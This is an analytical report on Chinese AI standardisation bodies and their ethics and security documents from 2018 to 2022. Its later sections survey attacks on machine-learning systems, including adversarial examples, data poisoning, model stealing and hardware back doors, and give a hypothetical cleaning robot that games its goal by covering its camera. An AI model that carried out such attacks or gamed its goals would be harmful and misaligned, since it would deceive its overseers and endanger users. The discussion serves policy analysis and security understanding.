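# Chinese technical standards bodies and AI ethics and security guidance, 2018–2022

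## The standards bodies and the kinds of document they issue

Between 2018 and 2022, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) and TC260 published white papers and a practice guide on the ethics and security of artificial intelligence (AI). CESI is a research institute under the industry ministry, and TC260 is China's national technical committee for information security standards. A technical standard sets out agreed terms, methods or requirements for a product or activity, so that makers, buyers and inspectors can work from the same text. Most of what the two bodies wrote about AI ethics in these years described dangers, offered advice and proposed standards for committees to write later, but was not itself a standard.

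### The organisations

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) oversees national standards and sets up the committees that write them. It is part of the State Administration for Market Regulation, a ministry-level agency under the State Council, China's cabinet.

CESI belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), where it is also called the Fourth Electronics Research Institute. It drafts texts, brings companies together and runs secretariats. For example, CESI (2018) compiled the first AI white paper under the guidance of an SAC department, with contributions from about thirty companies, universities and research institutes, including Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and the Chinese arms of IBM and Intel. Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018), in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, pointed out that most of the drafters came from the private sector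 and that civil society groups, which lead similar discussions in the United States, were absent.

TC260, by contrast, works under the leadership of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, together with SAC and MIIT, according to SESEC (2024), a European-funded project that follows Chinese standards work. Wang Jingtao, a CAC vice-administrator, chaired the committee in December 2024. USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*, an undated notice apparently from 2016, also names a CAC vice minister as chair, with officials of seven bodies as vice-chairs, including MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Secrecy Bureau. The committee has since replaced "information security" in its name with "cybersecurity" but kept the number 260.

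The same USITO notice shows that CESI houses TC260's secretariat and that a CESI vice-president, Gao Lin, was then its secretary-general. The notice predates the AI documents, but later evidence supports it. CESI's website carried TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), and CESI is listed first among the 29 institutions that wrote it.

Another committee, TC28, covers general information technology. It is the Chinese counterpart of the joint committee that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC run for that field. TC28 did most of the early work on AI standards. Zhao (2020) reported for SESEC that it gained a subcommittee for AI alone in the spring of 2020, again with CESI as secretariat. The subcommittee covers terminology, risk management, trustworthiness, governance and products, and some of this work is close to TC260's field.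 When TC28 began a new term in May 2026, its chair was a vice minister of MIIT and its secretary-general was a CESI vice-president, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week* (2026).

SAC set up the National Artificial Intelligence Standardization General Working Group in January 2018 to keep the committees' work from overlapping. According to SESEC's *SAC/TC28/SC42 AI Standards Week in 2025* (2025), the group plans the overall system of AI standards and decides which committee handles which technical content. CESI's president, Yang Xudong, presented the group's work report at the 2025 meeting.

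CESI is therefore involved at almost every point. It runs the offices of two committees, one chaired by the internet regulator and the other by the industry ministry, and its president speaks for the group that divides the work between them. CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) names the General Working Group and TC28's AI subcommittee as the bodies that guided it, and CESI was a leading member of both. The names Cheng Haixu, Cao Xiaoqi, Zhao Chunhao and Wang Xiaopu also appear in both the author list of TC260's 2019 white paper and the contributor list of CESI's 2021 paper. Similar wording in a CESI paper and a TC260 paper is thus weak evidence that the two institutions reached the same view independently.

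### Types of document and their legal force

China's revised Standardization Law, which took effect on 1 January 2018, divides standards into national, industry, local, community and enterprise standards. Only national standards can be mandatory. Under Article 2, in AppInChina's English text, mandatory standards "must be implemented", while the state "encourages adoption" of recommended ones. Article 2 does not mention white papers, research reports or practice guides. The table lists the types of document from weakest to strongest.

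| Document | Usual issuer | Force |
|---|---|---|
| White paper | CESI, or a TC260 working group | None; surveys a field and proposes standards |
| Research report | TC260's secretariat, or the General Working Group | None; prepares the ground for standards |
| Practice guide (TC260-PG) | TC260's secretariat | Voluntary advice |
| Association standard (T/CESA and others) | An industry association | Voluntary standard |
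| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | SAC | Voluntary, with state encouragement |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorises | Binding |
| Regulation | The State Council, or a ministry or agency such as the CAC | Binding |

CESI called its first white paper an "initial link" between AI technology, industry and standardisation, and promised to keep revising it. TC260 gives its research reports a similar role. In the foreword to TC260's *6G网络内生及边界安全技术与标准化研究* (2026), a report on 6G network security, the secretariat describes such reports as a technical reference for people who write or revise national standards.

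Practice guides are aimed at users. TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft of general rules for the safe use of AI, defines them in its foreword as "standards-related technical documents" that publicise standards and give practical guidance on laws, policies, current issues and incidents. The secretariat can issue one without taking it through the procedure for a national standard. For years the rules for these guides were looser than those for formal standards. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted TC260 cybersecurity standards practice guidelines* (2024) records that TC260 adopted a document on how to draft and manage them in October 2024. SESEC commented that a TC260 guideline of May 2026 "does not create new rules", and this applies to practice guides in general.

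Association standards, also translated as group or community standards, come from bodies such as the China Electronics Standardization Association (CESA, which is easy to confuse with CESI). Associations can move faster than the national system. By mid-2021 CESA had issued five AI standards, on matters such as evaluating deep learning algorithms and labelling data, and was studying a model for AI risk assessment. The table ranks documents by legal form alone, and places association standards above practice guides because practice guides are not legally standards. In practice, a company may well give more attention to a guide from a committee under the internet regulator than to an association standard.

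In the notes to individual recommendations in its 2026 draft, TC260 uses different verbs for binding and voluntary documents. It tells organisations to "meet" (满足) the government's measures on labelling AI-generated content and the accompanying mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, but to "refer to" (参考) GB/T standards and other practice guides. However, the language of these texts is often firmer than their legal status. For example, the draft's introductory summary says organisations "should" also meet the guides for their own sector, which are voluntary.

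Recommended standards also have some force in practice. Ding and his co-authors wrote that Chinese standards made for domestic policy "act more like a form of regulation", because they often fill in the details of a higher law and auditors can check companies against them even when they are not formally binding.

### How a recommended national standard is made

A GB/T standard begins as a proposal, often from a company or research institute, and the relevant working group reviews it. At a four-day TC260 meeting in May 2021, the groups discussed 73 national standards in progress and reviewed 86 proposals for new ones (SESEC, 2021).

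1. SAC approves the project and gives it a plan number. In 20261184-T-469, for example, the first four digits are the year and the T marks a recommended standard.
2. A drafting team of institutes, companies and universities writes the text.
3. The committee publishes a draft for comment (征求意见稿), and the team revises it in the light of the replies.
4. The committee's experts examine the revised text. If they pass it, the team prepares a draft for approval (报批稿), which goes up to SAC.
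5. SAC approves and publishes the standard under a permanent number that ends in the year of publication, such as GB/T 41867-2022.

SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) shows projects at different stages of development. Project 20261184, on a hardware security function, was out for public comment, while most of the projects listed near it were still "under drafting".

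A standard can take years to develop. The standard on AI terminology had a plan number from 2019, Zhao listed it as under development in April 2020, and it was published as GB/T 41867 in 2022. This delay matters when reading the white papers because their totals include unfinished and planned standards. CESI's 2021 paper gives a total of 215 AI standards, which covers those that Chinese organisations had "issued, approved, researched, and planned". "Approved" in such a list usually means that a project has permission to start, not that the standard has been published.

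### *Anquan*: safety or security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which appears in the titles of many of these documents and in the name of TC260, can mean either "safety" or "security". In English, "safety" usually concerns harm that a system causes through its own faults or unexpected behaviour, and "security" concerns protection against people who attack or exploit it. A self-driving car that misreads a road sign has a safety problem if it was poorly trained, and a security problem if somebody altered the sign to fool it. Chinese drafters can use *anquan* without saying which they mean.

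The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so an English translator has to choose between them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the 2019 white paper. In a note, the translator explains that "security" suits most of the paper better and that the English text "defaults to 'security'" wherever the choice is debatable. This is a reasonable rule for a paper from an information security committee, but a passage about accidents or uncontrollable behaviour may be translated as being about security. The number of times "safety" occurs in the translation is therefore a poor measure of how much the committee cared about it.

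Other translations vary even within a single document. In the English version of the 2018 white paper, the section on problems is titled "Safety, ethical, and privacy issues", but the matching group of proposed standards is called "Security/ethics standards". The English text of CESI's 2021 paper uses "safety and ethics" in the body and "security and ethics" in the diagram of the same scheme.

The most important term here is *lunli anquan* (伦理安全), literally "ethics *anquan*". TC260 used it in the title of its January 2021 practice guide, which SESEC (2021) translated as guidelines for preventing "Ethical Security Risks". When TC260 used the term again in a May 2026 guideline, SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) and Mok's *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) both translated it as "ethics-safety".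 The Chinese term had not changed, though an English reader could take the new translation for a shift from security to safety. "Ethical security risk", the established translation for the 2021 guide, has little to do with hacking and means harm that AI may do to social values, rights, fairness or responsibility.

### The mandate from above

The State Council prompted the standards bodies to take up AI. Its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, issued in July 2017, aimed for China to lead in a range of AI fields by 2030. The plan called for research on a framework of AI standards and for technical standards on cybersecurity, privacy protection and other matters, with initial AI standards due by 2020. Ding and his co-authors counted the Chinese word for "standards" 24 times in the plan and the word for "policy" 26 times.

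Much of the motive was commercial, since a company whose patents end up in a widely used standard earns royalties from everyone who builds to it. Chinese officials also wanted a stronger voice in international bodies than they had when others set the rules of the internet. CESI made the same case in 2018, arguing that China and the rest of the world were starting from roughly the same point and that quick work could win the "commanding heights" of standardisation.

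Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's general secretary, put more stress on danger. At a study session of the Politburo, the party's leadership body, in October 2018, he called for stronger assessment and prevention of potential risks from AI, and for AI that is secure, reliable and controllable. The word for "secure" is again *anquan*. The word for "controllable", *kekong* (可控), is almost as broad, since Chinese policy texts use it both for people's control over a machine and for a country's control over the technology it depends on.

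TC260's working group opened its 2019 white paper with Xi's call and then cited the State Council's plan. It concluded from the two that stronger standardisation was "the only way to ensure the security of AI". That claim suits a standards committee, but it goes further than either the call or the plan as the preface presents them.

### The documents in order of date

- January 2018: *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2018 Edition)*, compiled by CESI.
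- 2019: report on the ethical risks of AI, from the General Working Group.
- October 2019: *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*, from TC260's working group on big data security.
- July 2020: *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards System*, from SAC, the CAC, MIIT and two other ministries.
- January 2021: practice guide on preventing AI ethical security risks, TC260-PG-20211A ("the 2021 guide"), from TC260's secretariat.
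- July 2021: *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)*, compiled by CESI.
- January 2026: draft practice guide with general rules for the safe use of AI, from TC260's secretariat.
- May 2026: *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, from TC260.

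## The 2018 white paper and the 2019 ethical risk report

CESI posted its first AI white paper on its website on 24 January 2018. The main text is sixty pages long and mostly covers technology, industry and the standards China would need. Section 3.3, a little over three pages, deals with safety, ethics and privacy. It sets out two main principles, human interests and liability, which the General Working Group took up again in an April 2019 report on ethical risks.

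The section is available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), which Jeffrey Ding translated and Paul Triolo edited. A few points are clear only in the Chinese original, CESI's *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）* (2018).

The white paper gives public trust as its reason for raising these subjects. It says that AI can develop only if people believe it brings far more safety than harm. It gives privacy special weight because AI systems record and analyse more and more personal data, and people who fear for their privacy will not trust the technology. The paper therefore treats safety and ethics largely as conditions for the healthy growth of the industry.

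### The safety argument

The argument starts from what CESI calls the greatest feature of AI, its ability to run automatically and correct itself without human intervention. Once switched on, a system can make decisions without further instructions from an operator, and those decisions may have unexpected results. Even the designers and manufacturers may be unable to predict a product's risks accurately.

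CESI then compares AI with nuclear technology, which needs heavy infrastructure to pose a threat. AI needs only computers and the internet, so anyone with the right skills can build it anywhere and at any time. Outsiders cannot follow what a program is doing, and it is hard to control how far and how fast it spreads. CESI concludes that traditional regulation will not be enough and that regulators must turn to ethics. A system's initial settings influence how it achieves its goals, so those goals must match the interests and morals of most humans. The system should then make "relatively safe decisions" even when its surroundings change.

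A further proposal is that the law should give specific rights and duties to developers, manufacturers or service providers, and end users. Another is that China should work for worldwide regulatory principles and standards, because people in several countries may be involved in the same AI technology while their governments have no common agreement on it.

In DigiChina's translation, CESI is looking for a new way to "control AI technology", but "control" can mislead because the Chinese word is *guanzhi* (管制), which means control by a regulator. The passage is about how a state can govern a technology that spreads easily. Section 3.3 does not discuss how an operator could interrupt or overrule a running system. This omission matters because a system that needs no further instructions may still be able to receive them. A stop button or a human check on important decisions would be an obvious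 answer to unexpected results, but CESI moves on to design goals without considering either.

The claim about unexpected results holds up well for machine learning, because a system that learns patterns from data can behave in ways its makers never specified. The comparison with nuclear technology is weaker. In the same white paper, CESI explains that training a deep neural network takes an enormous amount of computing and that clusters of AI chips do most of this computing. Anyone training a large model from scratch therefore needs equipment that a government has some chance of finding. CESI's point is much stronger for people who run or adapt an existing program. The paper also describes companies releasing deep learning software as open source, which made such adaptation easier.

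A more serious problem is that the premises undermine the conclusion. If anyone can build AI unseen, a rule about design goals will affect only developers who are willing to follow it and those regulators can find. It may help with a careless company, but it does little about a criminal who wants the system to cause harm. Legal duties have the same weakness, since a court cannot hold an unidentified developer liable.

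CESI also doesn't say who decides what the interests and morals of most humans are. The subsection on ethics refers to deep reflection and broad consensus in society, but it proposes no consultation, vote or committee to establish that consensus. People's interests and morals can conflict, and something that suits the majority may harm a minority. In practice, whoever drafts the documents would decide, and no civil society groups took part in drafting this one.

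Checking the match is just as hard. CESI lists adaptation as a typical feature of AI, meaning that a system can adjust its parameters or update its model when its data, tasks or environment change. The more a system changes, the harder it is to predict its behavior from its initial settings. The claim that good goals will lead to fairly safe decisions in new environments therefore needs evidence, which section 3.3 does not provide.

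Section 4.5, on the need for standards, comes closest to proposing a test. In it, CESI proposes assessing AI products with measurable indicators, and gives self-driving systems and service robots as examples. In a separate item, it calls for standards and assessments for systems that directly affect people's safety and lives, and may threaten them, before these systems come into wide use. This is the paper's most practical safety proposal because it would apply at a definite time to a definite group of products. However, it does not specify the indicators, the level of risk at which a product would fail, or which organisation would carry out the assessment.

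The drafters knew this work would be difficult. In their list of problems facing standardisation, they wrote that standards on ethics and safety often lag behind technology and that this lag would lead to more disagreement.

Section 3.3 of the white paper addresses the AI of its day and does not take up the paper's discussion of more capable systems. That discussion distinguishes "weak" AI, which performs particular tasks without real reasoning, from "strong" AI, which would truly think and be aware of itself. It reports a view among American experts that strong AI was at least decades away. It also describes a possible route, copying the structure of the brain in hardware, as an engineering problem that people might solve within decades. The paper names general-purpose AI as the field's direction. The closest it comes to a rule for more capable machines is a remark in an earlier chapter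 that AI should ideally serve humans and should not harm them, especially not deliberately.

### Human interests and liability

CESI begins the subsection on ethics by calling AI an extension of human intelligence and of the human value system, then sets out its two principles.

Under the principle of human interests (人类利益原则), the ultimate goal of AI is to benefit humanity. For CESI, this includes respecting human rights, bringing the greatest possible benefit to people and the natural environment, and reducing technical risks and harm to society. The resulting duties fall mainly on government, which should use policies and laws to shape the social environment in which AI develops, teach people about AI ethics and safety, and alert society to the abuse of AI. The word for abuse, *lanyong* (滥用), can also mean "misuse", and CESI neither defines it nor gives an example.

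As an example of biased decisions, CESI describes a university that assesses applications using a machine learning algorithm trained on its past admissions decisions. If the people who made those decisions discriminated against women, intentionally or not, the data will reflect this. The algorithm may then make the bias worse through repeated calculation, and the bias will persist in society unless somebody corrects it.

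The example is sound but omits a step. A model trained once on old records will copy their bias but will not necessarily increase it. A vicious circle forms only if the algorithm's own decisions become new training data, so that each year's rejections train it to reject more women the next year. The example also shows a limit of the safety argument. Most people may accept the university's goal of choosing good students, but the harm comes from the data, so a check on the goal alone would miss it.

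The principle of liability (责任原则) requires a clear system of responsibility for both the development and the use of AI. It should be possible to hold the responsible engineers or department accountable during development, and there should be reasonable rules on liability and compensation when AI is used. CESI adds transparency as a further principle for development and the matching of rights and responsibilities as one for use.

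Transparency means that people should know how and why an AI system makes a particular decision. CESI says this is needed to predict how the system will develop and to decide who is liable. For example, people need to know why a neural network produces a certain output. CESI also asks for transparency about where data comes from, and warns that even a data set with no apparent problems may contain bias.

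The white paper's chapter on technology describes deep learning as having given up interpretability to learn more effectively. By CESI's own account, then, the principle requires something that the leading technique of the time did not offer. CESI does not say whether developers should avoid deep learning for sensitive decisions or whether a partial explanation would be enough. Section 4.5 returns to the "black box" problem and suggests standard frameworks that describe the parts of an AI system and what each part does. Such a framework would help a buyer understand how a product works in general, but it would not explain to a rejected applicant why the algorithm turned her down.

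Under transparency, CESI writes in a single sentence that developers should pay attention to the harm that can arise when multiple AI systems work together. The paper gives no example and does not develop the point. One possible case is two shops' pricing programs, which could each be harmless alone but push prices up by reacting to each other. An inspector who understood both programs separately might not foresee this, and it would be hard to say which shop was liable. The warning therefore affects both of CESI's reasons for transparency.

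The principle that rights should match responsibilities (权责一致) is a bargain between companies and the public. CESI says future laws and policies should require companies to keep proper records of necessary business data, and should put algorithms under supervision and commercial uses under reasonable review. In return, companies could still use intellectual property law and trade secrets to protect their core parameters. But a neural network's parameters are the numbers that determine its output, and an investigator may need them to find out what went wrong. CESI does not say who would decide when an investigation outweighs a company's right to secrecy.

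The drafters admitted that neither business nor government had fully put this principle into practice. They wrote that engineers and design teams tended to overlook ethics, that the industry was not yet used to considering everyone its products affect, and that companies had failed to balance trade secrets against transparency. These admissions carry some weight because many of the contributors were AI companies.

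Later readers counted the principles differently. Ding and colleagues listed four. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, lists three: human interest, liability, and consistency of rights and responsibilities. The Chinese text numbers only two and places the others under liability. Because transparency falls under liability, CESI wants people to understand an AI decision chiefly so that they can predict the system and find out who is accountable for it. The section does not address whether the person affected by the decision has her own right to an explanation.

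### Privacy and misuse by officials

CESI's discussion of privacy is more specific than its discussion of safety. CESI wrote that existing rules dealt with the collection of personal information either with or without a user's express consent. AI complicates this distinction because it can infer facts that nobody agreed to disclose. It can derive private information from public data, and it can use one person's online behaviour and relationships to learn about friends, relatives and colleagues who may never have been asked for consent.

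The drafters made four proposals:

- Laws and standards should regulate the collection and use of data directly, because the consent of the data's owner is not enough.
- Designers and developers should have practical standard procedures for protecting privacy in different situations.
- Regulation should cover the use of AI to infer more than people originally agreed to disclose.
- Researchers should explore "algorithmic agents", programs that would manage a person's consent and grant or refuse access to data as the situation required.

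The first and third proposals answer the problem well, since no consent form can list everything that a future algorithm might infer. The algorithmic agent is more speculative. It would itself be an AI system with access to a great deal of personal data, so its owner would have to trust it as much as the companies it dealt with. CESI was not alone in the idea, since its survey of foreign work includes P7006, a project by the engineers' association IEEE to develop a standard for AI agents that handle personal data.

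The same subsection covers the government's use of citizens' data. AI makes this data easier to collect and use, and CESI expected this to help departments understand the people they serve and offer them more personal services. It also wrote that the risks of improper use, by government departments and by the individuals who work in them, deserve enough attention.

CESI offers no specific remedy for the problem it warns about. Its first proposal, for direct regulation of data, could apply to the state, but CESI does not say that it should, and the standard procedures are for designers and developers. Elsewhere in the paper, CESI is enthusiastic about official uses of AI. In the preface, it looks forward to AI that can quickly detect changes in "collective consciousness and psychology" and improve "social governance". The chapter on applications describes video systems that recognise faces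 and detect gatherings of people. CESI never connects these uses with its warning, although the warning would most naturally apply to uses like these.

### The commentary by Ding, Triolo and Sacks

Ding and colleagues published their commentary in June 2018, on the same day as the translation. They called the paper's treatment of privacy "thoughtful and at times frank" and connected it with a wider debate in China, where the public wanted limits on companies' use of personal information but the government did not want rules strict enough to hold back AI. They saw this tension as unresolved and took the paper's ideas as proposals for discussion.

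In one example, they reported that the paper called for changes to how neural networks represent and compress data, to preserve privacy while data moves between platforms. Section 4.5 of the Chinese text does ask for standards on these matters, but its stated purpose is to stop platforms from locking in their users' data and to protect users' rights over it, which is closer to competition policy than to privacy.

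CESI's plan has five layers, from basic standards up to applications, and the safety and ethics category cuts across all of them. In principle, a chip and a medical app would both have to meet safety and ethics standards.

Ding and his co-authors were mainly concerned about China's influence abroad. In April 2018 a CESI vice-president, Sun Wenlong, led a large delegation to the first meeting of SC 42, the new AI subcommittee of the ISO and IEC joint committee. The delegation presented the white paper at the meeting, which was held in Beijing. The joint committee had indicated that it would press for SC 42 to cover social questions such as algorithmic bias. Ding and his co-authors thought that this could let Chinese organisations shape ethical norms as well as technical rules. If those organisations succeeded, policy might favour the interests of government-directed technical bodies and weaken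 the independent groups that inform the debate in North America and Europe.

The commentary itself contains evidence that this influence had not yet been achieved. The white paper's appendix lists about 200 AI standards, including planned ones. ISO and IEC were in the process of adopting twenty of these, nineteen in biometrics and one in robotics. The American National Standards Institute had won the secretariat of SC 42 after a hard contest, although Wael Diab, a senior director at Huawei, became the chair. Section 3.3 also gave the delegation little it could immediately turn into an international standard, because a standard needs checkable requirements.

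Ding and his co-authors thought the motives went beyond economics. Tests for facial recognition systems or service robots could prevent serious accidents and so reduce the risk of a public backlash, which fits the white paper's own emphasis on trust. MERICS similarly read the white paper as a sign that the government wanted to use technical standards to govern AI at home and abroad.

### The ethical risk report of April 2019

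The General Working Group published its *Artificial Intelligence Ethical Risk Analysis Report* (人工智能伦理风险分析报告) in April 2019. The full text was unavailable, so this account relies on a short summary in TC260's October 2019 white paper.

According to the summary, the report proposed two ethical guidelines. The principle of human fundamental interests (人类根本利益) is that AI's ultimate goal should be to achieve those interests. The principle of responsibility is that both the development and the use of AI need a clear system of responsibility, with transparency in development and "parity of authority and responsibility" in use. The 2018 white paper has the same structure, including the division between development and use. This is unsurprising, since TC260 counts that CESI white paper among the General Working Group's own publications.

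The 2019 report added one word, "fundamental", to the white paper's reference to human interests. The addition may mean that AI should serve people's basic needs before the wishes of a particular customer or company, but TC260's summary does not explain it. The summary also does not specify who would identify these interests, a gap that already existed in 2018.

Translators probably introduced the other differences in the English. The Chinese *zeren* (责任) can mean "liability" or "responsibility". In the phrase translated as "parity of authority and responsibility", the first character, *quan* (权), can mean rights or authority. The 2018 paper specifies that it means rights, such as a company's right to protect its trade secrets. The 2019 English version suggests a different rule, that whoever has the power to decide should also bear the responsibility.

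Despite the report's title, the summary doesn't list any risks, so it does not show whether the General Working Group sorted them into risks from algorithms, data and applications, or treated long-term and indirect risks separately. The security risks that TC260 analyses elsewhere in its white paper and the categories in the 2021 guide are not reliable evidence of how the report was organised. TC260 does mention that the General Working Group was studying a standard on analysing and assessing AI ethical risks. The report was probably meant to prepare for that standard.

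Some of the reasoning behind the two principles appears in a Chinese article of 19 April 2019, *“智能+”更应重视安全挑战* ("'Intelligence+' should take security challenges more seriously"). It quotes Guo Rui, an associate professor of law at Renmin University, which had contributed to the 2018 white paper. Guo stated the principles of human fundamental interests and responsibility in nearly the same words as TC260's summary, though the article does not mention the report. TC260's white paper also lists a Guo Rui among its authors and Renmin University among its institutions, so this is probably the same person.

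Guo argued that machines cannot yet make ethical decisions but that their decisions still have ethical consequences. The law normally applies to people and organisations, which can follow principles. Because AI simulates and extends human intelligence, Guo concluded, ethical principles should apply to AI systems too. This conclusion is doubtful if it means that machines have duties, since a system that cannot make ethical decisions cannot take responsibility for them. Guo's practical advice avoids this problem. He wanted clear rights and duties for developers, manufacturers or service providers, and users, so that self-driving cars and drones could be introduced safely. The 2018 white paper has almost the same list.

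Tian Haiping, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, pointed out in the same article how hard it would be to apply such a list. An AI product may involve a developer, a manufacturer, an operator and a telecoms company, so after a traffic or medical accident there may be no single party clearly responsible. Tian suggested designating a representative through whom rights and responsibilities could be settled. TC260's summary calls for a clear system of responsibility but does not explain how to divide the blame, which would be the main dispute in most serious accidents.

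TC260 included the report in a survey of ethical principles from around the world, and several of the other lists address human control more directly. The Asilomar principles, from a January 2017 conference on beneficial AI, list human control as a separate item. A British parliamentary committee proposed in 2018 that AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. In June 2019, two months after the report, an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight governance principles, including that AI should be "secure and controllable". MERICS called these the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to that time. The General Working Group's two principles, as TC260 summarised them, do not mention control. They would rule out an uncontrollable system only indirectly, on the grounds that it harmed human interests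 or left nobody accountable for its actions.

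## The 2019 white paper on AI security

TC260's working group on big data security studied how AI systems fail or come under attack, while the General Working Group was concerned with principles. Its white paper of October 2019 covers what TC260 calls "the security of AI itself". The paper lists far more dangers than section 3.3 of CESI's 2018 white paper and links many of them to properties that a standard could require.

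CESI's co-authors included Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, IBM's Chinese arm and several universities. Much of the material came from a research project that TC260 had started in 2018. CSET (2019) gives 1 November 2019 as the date of the online text, while SESEC dates the official release to a TC260 meeting on 27 December. A second edition, TC260's *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023), followed in May 2023.

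By 2019 the committee had standards for iris and fingerprint recognition and for personal data, and was working on smart door locks and vehicle electronics. It acknowledged that China had no official security standards for AI itself.

### Risk and the four kinds of attack

TC260 defines AI security risk as the possibility that a threat uses a vulnerability of AI assets to cause a security incident or affect the parties concerned. The assets are data, algorithm models, infrastructure, products and services, and industry applications. For example, a thief (the threat) might use an exposed port on a smart speaker (the vulnerability) to copy the owner's voice recordings (the asset).

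This definition comes from information security and suits deliberate attacks. It fits less well when a system fails without being attacked, because ordinary events such as fog or an unusual customer must then count as threats.

AI systems are still vulnerable to older cyberattacks, such as flooding a service with requests until it stops working. The working group describes four other kinds of attack, aimed mainly at systems that use machine learning.

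An **adversarial example** is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model confidently gives a wrong answer. The white paper cites research by Eykholt and colleagues in which small changes to a road sign made a vision system mistake it for a speed limit sign. The English translation calls the original sign a "parking sign", but it was almost certainly a stop sign. Attackers can use the same method to impersonate somebody in a face recognition system or to get spam past a filter.

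In data poisoning, an attacker adds carefully constructed false data to a model's training data. This requires access to the training data, so it works best against systems that keep learning from their users, such as recommendation systems. A dishonest seller could use thousands of fake accounts to praise a poor product until the system learns to promote it. The white paper advises developers to filter training data for abnormal entries.

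In **model stealing**, an attacker usually sends a model many queries and uses the answers to train a copy. Somebody could build a rival to a paid translation service this way, by training it on the service's translations. Other techniques recover the model's parameters or some of its training data, which may include personal information. If the model is stored on a phone, the attacker may be able to extract the file directly.

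The fourth kind, **AI system attacks**, targets the software and hardware around the model. In control-flow hijacking, an attacker changes the order in which a program runs its instructions and can bypass the model. A face-recognition door lock might then open without comparing any faces.

The working group sorts these attacks by the damage they do to confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three traditional aims of information security. Stealing a model breaches confidentiality because outsiders obtain secret data. Poisoning damages the integrity of the training data and may make the model unusable. Adversarial examples leave the training data intact but make the model's output unreliable.

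*The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan*, which the US government published in June 2019, had a similar list. It described adversarial examples, data poisoning and the extraction of training data as ways to make AI do, learn or reveal the wrong thing, and added that technical solutions "remain elusive".

### Hidden dangers in each asset

#### Algorithms

The first danger in algorithms is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which is a model's ability to keep working when someone or something disturbs its input. The white paper reports that a model's robustness against adversarial examples has a linear relationship with the logarithm of its error rate, so developers lose roughly the same amount of robustness each time they halve the error rate. If this pattern holds, a buyer who chooses the most accurate model may be choosing the one that is easiest to fool.

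Training data also cannot cover every situation a model will meet. Ordinary changes in light, angle or contrast can affect a vision system unpredictably. Biased training data can lead to discrimination, which the white paper describes as especially serious in crime evaluation, lending and hiring.

The working group attributes the "black box" problem partly to "emergence" (涌现性) and "autonomy". Emergence means that simple rules produce complex behaviour that no single rule explains. The group uses "autonomy" to mean that a deep learning algorithm can learn and "evolve" from unlabelled data without a programmer's intervention. This description overstates how independent such systems are, because people still choose the data, the network's structure and the measure of success.

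TC260 uses these two words to explain why people find algorithms hard to understand, not to warn about machines escaping control. The paper's opening chapter describes specialised AI as "lacking in autonomy" and general AI as still in its infancy.

#### Data

The white paper lists the dangers to data in order, from collection to storage. A self-driving car has to record its surroundings to avoid pedestrians, so it collects information about people who never agreed to this. Companies may train commercial products on public data sets that were released only for research. Once a developer has trained and deployed a model, it is difficult to honour a user's request to withdraw her data.

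Many companies hire outside workers to label data, and these workers may steal or contaminate it. Combining anonymous records with a company's own data can identify the people in them. The white paper also describes two cases from 2019. In Sweden, regulators fined a school 200,000 kronor for recording attendance with facial recognition. In China, the company SenseNets exposed facial recognition information on more than 2.5 million people, mainly because an internal database had no password.

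The SenseNets leak did not require a new kind of attack on AI, and an ordinary password would have made it much less likely. The leak therefore supports the working group's view that AI needs conventional security as well as new defences.

#### Infrastructure

Infrastructure includes chips, servers, sensors and the software frameworks that developers use to build models. Chinese security companies had repeatedly found vulnerabilities in frameworks and tools such as TensorFlow and Caffe. A flaw in a popular framework can affect every product built with it, and the white paper adds that open source communities often overlook security.

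The same list contains three dangers that go well beyond infrastructure:

- **Complexity.** AI systems often work in environments with too many possible states for anyone to test in detail, and may face situations that the designers never considered.
- **Unpredictable behaviour.** If a system keeps learning after deployment, unsupervised learning may largely determine its behaviour, which makes that behaviour hard to predict.
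- **Human interaction.** People react to a system in different ways, and changes in their reactions may affect its safety.

A delivery robot could pass thousands of tests and still fail in a situation no tester had thought of, such as a street festival. If it also learned from its daily work, it might later fail tests it had once passed. These two passages therefore weaken the case for relying on a single inspection before a product goes on sale.

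All three passages match NITRD's October 2016 *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* almost word for word. NITRD coordinates US government research on information technology. The white paper does not credit the plan and may have taken the wording from another document that repeated it.

NITRD listed four challenges, and the one missing from the white paper is "goal misspecification", in which the goals programmed into a system differ from the goals the programmer intended. For example, a cleaning robot with the goal of seeing no dirt might learn to cover its camera. The floor would still be dirty, even though nobody had attacked the robot and it was working as programmed.

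The drafters probably knew about this problem. *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* of 2019 kept all four challenges, and the white paper summarises that plan, including its call for research on long-term safety and on aligning AI with human values. CESI had also based its 2018 safety argument on choosing the right goals. Perhaps the working group thought a badly chosen goal did not belong under infrastructure, but neither does the unpredictability of a learning system.

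#### Applications

Products combine the weaknesses of all their parts and add new points of attack. A self-driving car can be attacked through its operating system, its communications, its cloud platform or a physical port that engineers use for repairs. An attacker with access to a smart speaker could take it apart and put a back door in its memory chip to listen to the owner.

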